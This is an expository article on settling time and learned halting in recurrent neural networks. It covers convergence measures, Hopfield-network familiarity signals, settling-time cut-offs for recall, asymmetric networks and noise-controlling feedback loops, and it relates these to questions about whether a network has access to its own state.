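# Settling time and learned halting as a neural network's access to its own state

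## Settling, halting and three questions to ask of each network

A recurrent neural network feeds its own activity back as input, updating its state repeatedly. The state is the full set of activity values in the network at one step. A feedforward network passes an input through its layers once and gives an answer after a fixed amount of work, whereas a recurrent network can run for a few steps or for hundreds. In many designs, the activity changes less and less until it hardly changes, and the number of steps this takes varies from one input to the next. Some recurrent networks also have a halting unit, a trained output computed from the current state and used to decide whether to stop.

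The time a network takes to settle and the value of its halting unit both depend on activity inside the network as well as on the input. The memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 is an early example of a network that settles. The looped language models of 2026, which send text through the same layers several times before producing the next word, are a recent example. Whether a network that settles quickly on a familiar input thereby has any access to its own state is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, and answering either part requires exact terms.

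### The repeated update

One line describes the whole computation:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u is the input, and F is the update, which is the same at every step once training is over. A fixed point is a state x* that the update leaves unchanged: F(x*, u) = x*. A network that reaches one stays there as long as the input stays the same. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced a design, also called deep equilibrium models, that takes the fixed point itself as the network's output. Repeating the update is the simplest way to find the fixed point, but any method of solving the equation works.

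An attractor is a stable state, or set of states, towards which nearby states move. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A pencil balanced on its tip, for example, is at rest, but the smallest push makes it fall. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, point out that an attractor can be a stable fixed point, a repeating cycle, or chaotic movement within a limited region. If a network has several attractors, its starting state determines which one it reaches.

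Animal experiments illustrate this. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which rats became familiar with a square enclosure and a circular one, then explored octagonal shapes in between. In the rats whose hippocampal cells had distinguished the two enclosures, the firing patterns for place switched abruptly from the square's pattern to the circle's, with little blending. A similar experiment found a more gradual change, so the hippocampus does not always work this way. In another study, monkeys looked at blends of two familiar pictures. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after a blend appeared, neurons in the visual cortex responded in proportion to the mixture. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, a neuron's response to blends near its preferred picture moved towards its response to the picture itself. On the attractor interpretation,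 the network was settling during this delay.

A loop is not guaranteed to settle. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) separates the question of whether a fixed point exists from the question of whether repeating the update leads to it. For example, the update that turns x into −x has a fixed point at zero, but a state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous update that maps a closed, bounded, convex set of states into itself, but it doesn't guarantee that repeating the update leads there. Banach's theorem guarantees both under the stronger condition that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor.

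*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how strongly the behaviour of an eight-unit recurrence depends on its settings. One setting, the carry, multiplies the old state before the update adds it to the new activity. Another, the gain, scales the connections between units. With a carry of 0.368 and a gain of 0.25, the state settles. Raising the gain to 0.8 makes it circulate indefinitely on a bounded path, and raising the carry to 1.2 instead makes it grow without limit. Banach's condition guarantees settling only for gains below 0.117, well under the 0.25 at which the state still settles.

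### What settling time measures

Settling time is the number of steps, or the time, until the state changes by less than a chosen tolerance. To find it, one needs a convergence measure, a number computed from successive states or outputs that says how much they still change. The usual choice is the relative change,

r(t) = ‖x(t+1) − x(t)‖ / ‖x(t)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0.02 means that the last update moved the state by 2% of its own size. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, use this 2% threshold for a looped language model, and they require the change to stay below it at every later step they observe. That extra requirement is sensible. In the eight-unit recurrence above, the steps shrank overall but grew a little again around the eighth, and a rule that accepts the first small change could fire just before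 such a rebound.

Suppose now that the distance to the fixed point shrinks by the same factor k, somewhere between 0 and 1, at every step. A state that starts at distance d lies at distance d·kᵗ after t steps. Setting this equal to the tolerance and taking logarithms gives

settling time ≈ ln(d / tolerance) / ln(1/k)

rounded up to a whole step. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows*, prove the general version: if each step shrinks the distance by at least the factor k, this many steps are always enough. With a tolerance of 0.02 the formula gives the following.

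| Starting distance d | Factor k | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 16 |

In the last two rows, a network that started close and moved slowly takes 16 steps, and so does one that started ten times farther away and moved faster. The step count alone can't distinguish the two cases. An input may settle quickly because it resembles something stored, which shortens the starting distance. It may also settle quickly because the evidence pushes hard in one direction, and then the cause may be the rate, since the input is part of the update and can change k. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) attributes the number of iterations to both the network's contraction rate and the difficulty of the input. Difficulty could affect either the starting distance or the rate.

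Starting distance seems to matter in practice. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) trained language models in which one network makes a first guess and a second network refines it to a fixed point. Refinement took an average of 14.8 iterations when it started from zero and 8.4 when it started from the first guess. However, they trained each variant separately, so training may have changed the contraction rate too. A cleaner test would change only the starting state of a single trained network. Yoo and colleagues describe such a choice for their text generators, which can start each round of refinement either from zero or from the previous round's result. Under contraction, both starts lead to the same fixed point, and only the number of steps differs.

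The full trajectory, the sequence of states a network passes through on one input, contains more information than the step count. In the simple case where a state moves straight towards its fixed point, each change is k times the one before, so dividing one change by the previous one gives k. The changes begin 0.010, 0.009 for the table's third row and 0.22, 0.17 for the fourth, so a record of the steps makes the two cases easy to tell apart. Real trajectories curve and rotate, which makes the estimate rougher, but a component that receives successive states can still estimate k better than one that receives only the final count.

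A small change also doesn't guarantee that the state is near the fixed point, because the state may just be moving slowly. The formula counts steps until the state is near the fixed point, but a working system usually doesn't have the fixed point to compare with and has to go by the change. Gokavarapu, Ch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses*, give the conversion for contractions: the remaining distance is at most the latest change divided by (1 − k). For k = 0.5, a change of 0.02 leaves a distance of at most 0.04, but for k = 0.9 it can leave 0.2. At k = 0.99 and a starting distance of 1, the first update moves the state by only 0.01, so a rule with a tolerance of 0.02 stops at once, with 99% of the distance remaining.

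### Stopping by rule and stopping by training

The loop needs a stopping rule, and the simplest kind is one written by a programmer. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) gives the basic form, which repeats the update until two successive states differ by less than a tolerance. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use the relative version and add a maximum number of steps in case the state never settles. The programmer chooses the tolerance, and the signal's meaning is clear from the formula.

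A halting unit gets its meaning from training instead. Its connection weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until stopping where the unit indicates gives good results by whatever standard the training used. Its value might end up following how settled the state is, the difficulty of the input, the probability of a right answer, or some regularity of the training data that has little to do with any of these. Researchers can't tell which from the architecture alone, so they have to test for it. A unit that receives only the current state may still have information about change. The current state and the input together determine the next state, so the size of the coming change can in principle be computed from them, though a particular unit may not compute anything like it.

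### Settled, confident and correct

Settling, confidence and correctness are separate properties, so a network that has stopped changing is not necessarily sure of its answer, and one that is sure is not necessarily likely to be right. A network is settled when its state changes by less than the tolerance. Confidence is a graded signal of how likely the system's answer is to be right. Correctness depends on the answer and the problem, and nothing inside the network has to reflect it.

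A network's state can settle while its output remains uncertain. For example, a network choosing between two options may come to rest with its output at 0.5 for each. The state can also settle on a wrong answer. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that translate into incorrect solutions "spurious fixed points". *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found them in a small recurrent puzzle solver, where a state that began nearer the wrong attractor than the right one could stay trapped there indefinitely. Numerical computing has long had the same problem. A textbook on traffic modelling, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), warns that a stopping rule based on how much the solution changes cannot distinguish a procedure that has stabilised near the best value from one stuck somewhere worse.

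The reverse also happens. *Reasoning on the Simplex* examined the states at which a solver called the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model halted on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The solver got 89% of them right, but none of the halted states had settled by a tolerance of 0.001 on the relative residual (the change that one more update would make). The median residual was 0.031, so more than half of the same states had settled by a tolerance of 0.05.

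A network settles in some respect and to some tolerance, so the choice of what to measure can change whether it counts as settled. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) links slow convergence near a solution to a slow oscillation in the state, and proposes a network whose raw state keeps rotating while a description that ignores the rotation converges.

### Three questions

Three terms from the philosophy of mind help describe where such a signal sits. In same-order awareness, the awareness of a mental state belongs to that state itself rather than to a second state about it. A higher-order state represents another state of the same system, as the thought that one is in pain represents the pain. A separate monitor, such as an oven thermometer, is a component distinct from the state it reads and could be removed without changing that state.

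What does the signal track? A correlation with accuracy helps, but it doesn't show whether the signal follows familiarity, difficulty, the strength of the evidence or just how close the final state is to the starting state. Experiments that vary one of these while holding the others steady are more informative. For settling time, this means at least separating the effects of starting distance and contraction rate.

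Does anything in the system use the signal, so that altering it changes behaviour? Huang and colleagues plot relative change to study convergence, but the model doesn't use this measurement and produces the same text whether or not anyone computes it. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's models, a similar quantity determines when the loop stops, so a false value would change the number of steps. It might hardly change the answer, though, because their trained language models performed best after a single refinement step and almost as well with none. An experimenter who alters a signal therefore has to specify whether the running time or the output is expected to change.

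Is the reader part of the state, a separate component, or an outside observer? A researcher looking at a plot of the state is an outside observer. The programmed stopping rule is a separate component, because without it the loop would go through the same states up to the point where the rule would have stopped it, and then keep running. A halting unit is harder to classify. If its value only ends the loop, it can be removed in the same way, but if the update also takes that value as input, removing the unit changes the states.

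## Rate of change as a sign of familiarity in Hopfield's memory network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that completes a memory from part of it. His example was a reference to a physics paper. Given only the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", the memory should return both authors, the journal, the volume and the page. He also listed familiarity recognition among the network's abilities, and near the end of the paper he briefly reported that the network's activity changes faster at first when an input is new than when it is old.

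### Storing and recalling patterns

The network has N units, and each is either on (1) or off (0). Hopfield stored patterns with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The weight of the connection between units i and j is

T(i,j) = Σ (2Vᵢ − 1)(2Vⱼ − 1)

where the sum runs over the stored patterns and Vᵢ is the value of unit i in each of them. A pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units have the same value in it and subtracts 1 if they differ. No unit has a connection to itself.

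To recall something, one sets the units to the input pattern and lets them update without further input. Units update one at a time and at random, each at an average rate W. An updating unit adds up the weights from all the units that are on, then switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below zero.

Hopfield showed that this process has to stop, using a quantity called the energy:

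E = −½ Σ T(i,j) Vᵢ Vⱼ

When one unit changes, the change in energy is the unit's change times its total input, with the sign reversed. A unit switches on only when this input is positive and off only when it is negative, so every switch lowers the energy. Because the network has a finite number of states, the energy must eventually stop falling, and the network settles at a fixed point. When few patterns are stored, the fixed point is usually one of them. In trials with 30 units, 5 patterns and random starting states, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its inverse (the pattern with on and off swapped). Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

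Stored patterns interfere with each other as their number grows. In a network of 100 units, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for N units, and *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) describes memory as completely lost beyond roughly that load.

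### Five hundred patterns in a hundred units

Hopfield then deliberately overloaded the network, storing 500 patterns in 100 units. None of the stored patterns was stable, so recall was impossible. He started the network from various states and counted how many times units changed over a time of 1/(2W), half the average interval between one unit's updates. This count usually distinguished familiar starting states from unfamiliar ones, which produced more changes, but he gave no error rate.

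The interference analysis he used to explain the recall limit also explains this result. When the network starts in a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each unit towards its current value with an average strength of N/2, or 50. The other 499 patterns add a random push with a standard deviation of √(499 × 50), or about 158, which is enough to reverse the total push on about 38% of the units. An unfamiliar state gets only the random push, which points the wrong way for half of the units. With 38 of its 100 units due to change, a stored pattern has no chance of being stable, but it is still more stable than an unfamiliar state.

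About 50 updates occur during the period in which Hopfield counted changes. That gives about 19 changes for a stored pattern and 25 for a new one, ignoring the effect of early changes on later ones. Counts this small vary by several from run to run, so the two ranges overlap, which fits Hopfield's "most of the time".

This signal measures convergence before most units have updated even once, and it works even though the stored pattern is not a fixed point. Other memory networks use a different measure, settling time, which is how long the network takes to complete a recall.

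### Deriving the energy signal

Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, compared two signals that could distinguish old patterns from new ones. One is the energy of the state at a given moment, and the other is the slope, the rate at which the energy changes. They credit Hopfield with proposing the slope, but he counted changes in the state, whereas the slope also weights each change by how much it alters the energy.

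Their units take the values +1 and −1, and the network stores M random patterns with the weights w(i,j) = (1/N) Σ xᵢxⱼ, again summed over the patterns. They define the energy as E = −Σ w(i,j) sᵢsⱼ, where s is the current state. The overlap m between the state and a stored pattern is the average of xᵢsᵢ over all the units. It is 1 if the two are identical, −1 if one is the inverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Substituting the weights into the energy gives

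E = −N Σ m²

with one term for each stored pattern.

Suppose that the input is an old pattern. Its overlap with itself is 1, so that term contributes −N. Its overlap with any other stored pattern is random, with mean 0 and variance 1/N, so N·m² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. There are M − 1 such terms, and for large M they add up to a mean of about −M and a variance of about 2M. A new pattern has only the random terms. Therefore:

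- for an old pattern, the energy has mean −(N + M) and variance 2M
- for a new pattern, the energy has mean −M and variance 2M

The signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation, is N/√(2M). Cortes and colleagues define capacity as the number of patterns at which this ratio falls to 1, so the capacity is N²/2. The −M in both means comes from each unit's connection to itself, which Cortes and colleagues include in the weights. Setting these self-connections to zero, as Hopfield did, changes the means to −N and 0 but leaves the gap the same.

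With Hopfield's numbers, N = 100 and M = 500, the average energy is −600 for old patterns and −500 for new ones. The standard deviation is √1000, or about 32, so the ratio of the difference between the means to the standard deviation is about 3.2. A threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 6% of patterns. Greve, Sterratt and colleagues (2008), in *Optimal learning rules for familiarity detection*, simulated a network of this size and reported a ratio of about 10, but they define the ratio as the square of the one used here, so the results agree.

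The slope does slightly worse than the energy. At these numbers and without noise, the formula Cortes and colleagues derive for the slope gives a ratio of about 2.6, which means an error rate of roughly 10%. In a network of 1,000 units, they put the slope's capacity at 96% of the energy's.

### Recognising many patterns and recalling few

A ratio of 1 is a lenient standard, because a halfway threshold then misclassifies about 31% of patterns. In *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001) required 99% accuracy. Using a similar calculation, they found that the energy can distinguish old from new for up to 0.023N² patterns. They give 0.145N as the limit for recall.

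| Task and standard | Limit | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.145N | 14 | 145 |
| Familiarity from the energy, 1% errors | 0.023N² | 230 | 23,000 |
| Familiarity from the energy, ratio of 1 | N²/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Hopfield's 500 patterns were more than thirty times the recall limit. They were also about twice the number at which the energy is 99% accurate, so even the energy, the better of the two signals, would be expected to be wrong occasionally.

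*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains why a network of N units can recognise about N² patterns but recall only about N. Its N² connections can store an amount of information roughly proportional to N². Recalling a pattern takes about N bits, one for every unit, so the network has room for about N patterns. Recognising a pattern takes only one bit, to mark it as old or new, so the network has room for about N². This larger capacity doesn't come from getting more information out of the connections, since Greve and colleagues calculate that the familiarity signal yields at most 0.057 bits per connection, while recall in a Hopfield network yields 0.14.

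Sparse coding, in which only a small share of the units is active in any pattern, greatly raises the capacity for recall. Bogacz and Brown (2002) found in *The restricted influence of sparseness of coding* that sparse coding generally gives familiarity networks little or no advantage. This fits the same explanation, because a sparse pattern takes fewer bits to recall but still takes one bit to recognise.

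### Why the signals fade

Both signals are short-lived. Cortes and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 neurons with 50 stored patterns, in which every neuron updated once per unit of time. Right after the input, old and new patterns differed clearly in both energy and slope, but the differences had almost disappeared after four or five units of time.

This happens because the network settles. An old pattern starts at or near a minimum of the energy and stays there. A new pattern starts higher, and the updates lower its energy until it also reaches a minimum, usually a stored pattern. Its energy is then about the same as an old pattern's, and the slope is zero in both cases. Someone who saw only the final state couldn't tell whether the input had matched a stored pattern from the start or the updates had turned it into one. The information about familiarity is present early and disappears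 as recall completes. Cortes and colleagues point out that this order matches human memory, where a sense of familiarity tends to come before recollection.

Fifty patterns in 1,000 units is well below the recall limit, so the simulation doesn't reproduce Hopfield's overloaded network. The slope would have to fade in an overloaded network too, because it is zero at any fixed point. The difference in energy between old and new inputs is less certain to fade, since they could settle into minima of somewhat different depth.

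Noise affects the two signals differently. Cortes and colleagues add it through a temperature setting. At low temperature a unit nearly always follows its total input, and at high temperature its value is close to random. The energy at the moment of input doesn't depend on temperature, because no unit has updated yet. The slope of the energy at that moment becomes a better signal as the temperature rises, even though noise makes recall worse. At low temperature an old pattern hardly changes, so the signal comes entirely from the falling energy of new patterns. At high temperature the noise breaks up old patterns, and their energy climbs steeply. New patterns start at a higher energy, so theirs does not climb as steeply. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the spread of the slope that Cortes and colleagues predicted did not match their simulations at high temperature. After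 every unit has updated once, noise weakens both signals.

So fast change indicates a new input only when there is little noise. With a lot of noise, the energy of an old pattern changes faster than that of a new one, and a reader would need to know whether it is rising or falling. Hopfield's count would do even worse. If every update set a unit at random, half of the updates would change something whatever the input was, so the count would contain no information about familiarity.

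### What the signal tracks

The energy depends on the squares of the overlaps, so it measures how closely a state resembles what the network has stored. A state that resembles it closely has usually been stored, but not always. Bogacz and colleagues note that the inverse of a stored pattern has the same energy as the pattern itself, so it would count as familiar even though every unit differs.

They also show that weak resemblances to many stored patterns can together make a new pattern seem familiar. They generated a random 50-bit pattern and stored 15 others that each shared 10 of its bits, but not the pattern itself. Their familiarity network, which computes something close to the energy, classified the unstored pattern as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 runs. People make a similar mistake when they hear a list such as "sugar, sour, chocolate" and later report having heard "sweet".

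Correlated inputs are a more general problem, because the derivation above assumes that a new pattern overlaps with the stored ones only by chance. If all patterns resemble each other to some degree, as the responses of real neurons do, a new pattern also has low energy, and the stored patterns interfere more. Bogacz and Brown (2003), in *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, found that with correlated inputs, anti-Hebbian networks could recognise up to thousands of times more patterns than Hebbian ones. The anti-Hebbian rule weakens the connections between units that are active together, so a familiar input produces a smaller response.

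In *Computational models can replicate the capacity of human recognition memory*, Androulidakis, Lulham and colleagues (2008) tested the energy signal against a 1973 experiment in which people saw up to 10,000 pictures once each. Those who saw all 10,000 later picked the old picture out of a pair 83% of the time, which amounts to about 6,600 pictures retained after correcting for guessing. The number retained followed a power law of the number seen. With uncorrelated patterns, the energy model also produced a power law once the researchers gave it random starting weights, although it was steeper than people's. With realistic correlations between patterns, the energy model no longer produced a power law, while the anti-Hebbian model was hardly affected.

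More recent work supports the high capacity of familiarity memory but not the Hebbian rule. Ji-An, Stefanini and colleagues (2023), in *Face familiarity detection with complex synapses*, found that the number of faces a network can recognise grows almost as the square of the number of neurons, so this growth isn't limited to random patterns. Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott, in *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, found that optimising the learning rule for networks that had to recognise repeated inputs favoured an anti-Hebbian rule.

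None of this work tested Hopfield's rate of change. Androulidakis and colleagues computed the energy of the input directly, without letting the network settle, as did Greve and colleagues, who mention the slope only to say that it does not outperform the energy. The evidence for the rate of change comes from one experiment by Hopfield and from calculations and simulations by Cortes and colleagues, all with random patterns.

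### Who could read it

Hopfield remarked that only neurons or devices that average over the whole group of units could read this kind of familiarity. His analysis of interference shows that a unit in the overloaded network has a 38% chance of being ready to change if the input is old and a 50% chance if it is new, so a single unit's behaviour is almost worthless as evidence. Detecting the difference requires counting changes across many units, and no unit in the network does that. Each one receives a weighted sum of current activity, with no record of which other units have just changed.

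Nothing in the network uses the count either, so an outside observer has to read it. Bogacz and colleagues make this point about the energy. They write that the network itself does not discriminate old from new, and that "an external agency" sets up the pattern and calculates the energy.

They then designed a network in which neurons detect familiarity. One layer represents the input. Each neuron in the next layer gives an unreliable signal of whether the input is familiar, and a few decision neurons fire if most of these signals indicate that it is. The decision neurons are the kind of averaging device that Hopfield described. Using neurons instead of calculating the energy directly halves the capacity, to about 0.012N² patterns, which is still far more than the capacity for recall.

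Hopfield's network doesn't use its familiarity signal, but this network uses a similar one to control whether it stores an input. If the decision neurons fire, they trigger inhibition that silences the judging layer, and the network doesn't store the input again. If they don't fire, the judging layer stays active and its connections change, which stores the new pattern. A false reading would therefore alter what the network learns. Unlike Hopfield's network, however, this one doesn't settle, so it has no settling to measure. Bogacz and colleagues first tried recurrent versions but abandoned them because the simulated neurons fired too regularly to resemble real ones. Their final design passes activity mainly forwards and can reach a decision in about 10 milliseconds.

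Hopfield's paper also describes a way to detect unfamiliar inputs without an averaging device. Raising the threshold at which units switch on makes the all-off state a likely one for the network to settle into. Any input that isn't close enough to a stored pattern then ends in that state, which he describes as positive recognition that the input is not familiar. Here the network's own state reflects the unfamiliarity, which matters for same-order views of awareness. This method depends on stored patterns being stable, so it would not have worked with 500 patterns in 100 units.

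Much later, in *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, Hopfield proposed that one brain area could judge whether a retrieved memory is reliable from the pattern of activity it receives, even if the area that retrieved the memory can't represent this. The signal here is the pattern rather than how fast the activity changes, but the part that reads it is again outside the network that recalls the memory.

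The decision neurons of Bogacz and colleagues are harder to classify because they fit the definition of a separate monitor only at first. Removing them would not change the judging layer's first response to an input. But a moment later, without their inhibition, the judging neurons would keep firing at familiar inputs and store those inputs again.

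## Memory networks that stop or adjust recall by how it settles

Hopfield counted changes in the first moments after an input, but one can also measure how long the network takes to settle. Tanaka and Yamada (1993), in *The Characteristics of the Convergence Time of Associative Neural Networks*, analysed this time in a recurrent memory network and a layered one. In both, a successful recall settled quickly on a stored pattern, and the time it took grew as log N, where N is the number of units. A failed recall either never settled or moved slowly towards a spurious state, which is stable but matches no stored pattern. Simulations with 1,000 units confirmed the difference.

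### Why successful recall is fast

Suppose that an input differs from a stored pattern in d units. If it is close enough to the pattern, each wrong unit needs only one update to become right, and the right units stay right. Recall then takes as long as it takes for every wrong unit to get a turn. Ruppin and Yeshurun (1996), in *Recall and Recognition in an Attractor Neural Network Model of Memory Retrieval*, calculate this time for units that update one at a time and at random. When i wrong units remain, the next update picks one of them with probability i/N, so the next correction takes N/i updates on average. Adding up these waits gives

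expected updates = N (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d) ≈ N ln d

Each unit gets one turn per N updates on average, so the time in turns is about ln d. If a tenth of the units are wrong, the full sum gives 5.2 turns for a network of 1,000 units and 7.5 turns for one of 10,000. To test the formula, Ruppin and Yeshurun simulated a network of 500 units with 10 stored patterns. They started the network 20 units away from a pattern and counted recall as complete once it came within 10. The formula predicts about 347 updates, and the simulations took between 300 and 400.

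Recall can be even faster when few patterns are stored. Komlos and Paturi (1988) proved that recall time grows only as log log N if the network stores fewer than N/(4 log N) patterns and the input differs from one of them in at most 2.4% of the units. The network can't reach this speed if its units update in random order.

Ruppin and Yeshurun attribute the slowness of failed recall to the shape of the energy function, since spurious states have higher energy than stored patterns and attract fewer of the states around them, with a weaker pull. The signals a unit receives are then weak and conflicting, and a unit that has just switched may have to switch back when others change. In their simulations, random inputs that ended in spurious states took many more updates than those that ended in stored patterns.

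### Choosing a cut-off and keeping the time

A time cut-off uses this difference to classify a recall as successful if the network settles before the cut-off and as failed if it doesn't. With 500 units, 20 of them wrong, a successful recall takes about 1,800 updates on average. A cut-off there would reject about 43% of successful recalls, because the last few wrong units are often not updated for a long time. A cut-off at 3,000 updates would reject only about 5%, but it would also give failed recalls more time to settle and be counted as successful.

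Ruppin and Yeshurun build such a cut-off into their definition of recognition. They count recall as successful when the network moves from a cue to the neighbourhood of the nearest stored pattern. Recognition is successful when the number of units changing per unit of time falls below a threshold within a set interval after the input appears. An earlier version of the model, in *An Attractor Neural Network Model of Recall and Recognition*, instead required the network to reach a stable state within the interval. In both versions the network runs in the same way for recall and recognition, and only the readout differs. Unlike recall, recognition can be checked without knowing the stored pattern, by counting changes and tracking time.

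Tanaka and Yamada write that convergence time can reveal success or failure "without any additional procedure". The final state doesn't have to be compared with the stored patterns, but something still has to count the updates, detect when the changes stop and compare the count with the cut-off, and none of the units does this. Ruppin and Yeshurun acknowledge the problem, noting that a fixed interval seems to require an internal "clock".

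Settling time depends on more than whether the input is old, so the cut-off also has to suit the network. When Ruppin and Yeshurun added noise to the updates, the same inputs took longer to settle as the number of stored patterns grew. A cut-off that works for a short list could therefore reject items from a longer list that the network still stores stably. They also stored some patterns up to 15% more strongly than others, and the stronger ones settled faster. With a cut-off of 950 updates, the network recognised more of the strongly stored patterns.

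New inputs that resemble a stored pattern cause the opposite error, as they do with the energy signal. The network settles quickly on these inputs, so the model predicts more false recognition for similar items, as Ruppin and Yeshurun acknowledge.

One of their experiments suggests that recall can fail without taking much longer. Each pattern they stored included a shared context, which represented the circumstances in which a person learned a list. Reversing half of this context in the input made recall succeed far less often but raised the average number of updates needed to settle by only 5%. If that average includes the failed recalls, many of them must have settled almost as quickly as the successful ones, so a limit on settling time would have missed them.

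### Networks that keep moving when recall fails

Hopfield's network always settles because its connections are symmetric, meaning the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Failed recalls therefore settle too, and once they have, stability no longer distinguishes them from successful ones.

Parisi (1986), in *Asymmetric neural networks and the process of learning*, removed the symmetry and found that strong asymmetry may be crucial for learning. In a later lecture, *Attractor Neural Networks* (1994), he explains that an asymmetric network still settles near a stored pattern if the input is close enough to it. Otherwise, the network doesn't reach a fixed point, and its units keep changing in an apparently random way.

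Two units are enough to show how asymmetry can prevent settling. Suppose unit A pushes unit B towards A's own value, while B pushes A towards the opposite of B's value. If both are on, A switches off and B follows. A then switches on again, B follows, and the cycle repeats forever. With symmetric connections, this can't happen when units update one at a time, because every switch lowers the network's energy.

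*Memory Networks with Asymmetric Bonds* (1986) supports the idea in networks with noisy, continuous-valued units. Asymmetric connections made the spurious states unstable and left the stored patterns largely intact, though the patterns tolerated somewhat less noise than in a symmetric network.

Parisi's simplest example starts with Hopfield's weights and deletes connections at random, deciding separately for each direction between a pair of units. If each connection survives with a small probability z, the network can store 2z/π patterns per unit. With 10,000 units and z = 0.01, that is about 64 patterns, compared with about 1,400 in the fully connected network. But the remaining connections are used more efficiently. Each unit has only about 100 incoming connections, so the network stores about 0.64 patterns for each connection a unit receives, compared with 0.14 in the full network.

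Asymmetry also changes the effect of waiting. In Parisi's network, a failed recall keeps changing, so a long wait makes it easier to distinguish from a successful one. An observer still has to compare the state at different times, because a single snapshot shows only which units are active, not whether the state is still changing.

Parisi calls a memory of this kind "cognitive" because "it knows when a correct result is obtained", but this is too strong. A misleading cue can make the network settle on the wrong stored pattern just as it would on the right one. And although activity differs between success and failure, no component of the network detects the difference or uses it to decide anything. The difference might still affect learning. A Hebbian rule acting on a settled state would repeatedly strengthen the same connections, whereas the changes from wandering activity would tend to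 cancel out. The network would then learn mainly from what it had recognised, without any component having to judge whether recall had succeeded.

### Letting early signs of recall control the noise

Lewenstein and Nowak went further in 1989 with networks that measure how recall is going and adjust it while it is under way, which they called "self-control". Winkielman, Ziembowicz and Nowak (2015), in *The coherent and fluent mind*, describe the design as a Hopfield-type network with a controlling system that works as a feedback loop.

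Winkielman and Huber (2009), in *Dynamics and Evaluation*, define two measures that the controlling system can use. Volatility is the number of units changing state, which is essentially what Hopfield counted. Coherence is the extent to which the signals a unit receives from other units push it toward the same state. *Novelty based feedback regulation in artificial neural networks* adds a third measure, the strength of the local field, which is the total input to a unit. Measuring volatility requires comparing successive states, but each unit already computes its total input in order to update. The controlling system still has to combine the values from many units, because it judges the network as a whole.

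The measurement then sets the noise level, or temperature T. In Ruppin and Yeshurun's version of the Hopfield network, a unit with total input h switches on with probability

½ (1 + tanh(h/T))

For an input of 1, this probability is almost 100% at T = 0.2, 88% at T = 1 and 60% at T = 5.

Ruppin and Yeshurun explain how a loop of this kind could replace the clock in their definition of recognition. Using the rate of change as the measurement, it works as follows:

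1. The input sets the starting state, and the units begin to update at some initial noise level.
2. The controlling system measures how many units are changing.
3. If the number is falling, the system lowers the noise. If the network has not settled after some time, the noise gradually rises.
4. The units continue to update at the new noise level, and the system measures them again.

This positive feedback pushes the network towards one of two outcomes. Near a stored pattern, few units change, so the noise falls and disturbs the state even less. Far from any stored pattern, continued change raises the noise, which causes more change, until the activity becomes chaotic. Ruppin and Yeshurun treat this chaotic state as the sign that recognition has failed. The result resembles Parisi's network, but here the connections can stay symmetric, because the rising noise prevents the network from settling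 in a spurious state.

The loop could also explain why people take varying amounts of time to reject an item that was not on a list, with a few rejections taking very long. A fixed cut-off would make all rejections take about equally long. In the loop, the time until the activity becomes chaotic varies from one input to another, so Ruppin and Yeshurun expect rejection times to vary as well. This was a proposal; they simulated response times only for correct recognition of old items.

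Because the controlling system reads early activity, it can respond before recall is complete. Winkielman and colleagues report simulations in which this signal distinguished familiar inputs before the network had recalled them. They also describe a version that stops recognition when coherence is low, so the network does not spend time searching for a pattern it has not stored. Winkielman and Nowak (2005), in *Dynamics of cognition-emotion interface*, propose that quick monitoring of coherence underlies both the feeling of familiarity and the liking that often comes with it.

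Later work used the term "self-control" for a different mechanism. *Adaptive Thresholds for Neural Networks with Synaptic Noise* (2007) describes networks in which the threshold for switching on adapts during recall, depending on the interference between stored patterns and how active those patterns are. Adapting the threshold improves recall, but it doesn't test whether the input is familiar or recall is succeeding.

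### What a false reading would change

These designs differ in what an error in the signal would affect. In Tanaka and Yamada's networks, a wrong measurement of convergence time would mislead whoever was reading it, but the network would still reach the same state. With Ruppin and Yeshurun's fixed interval, a wrong count could turn a "yes" into a "no", again without affecting the units. Parisi's network contains no measurement to falsify, so an experimenter could change the outcome only by changing the activity itself.

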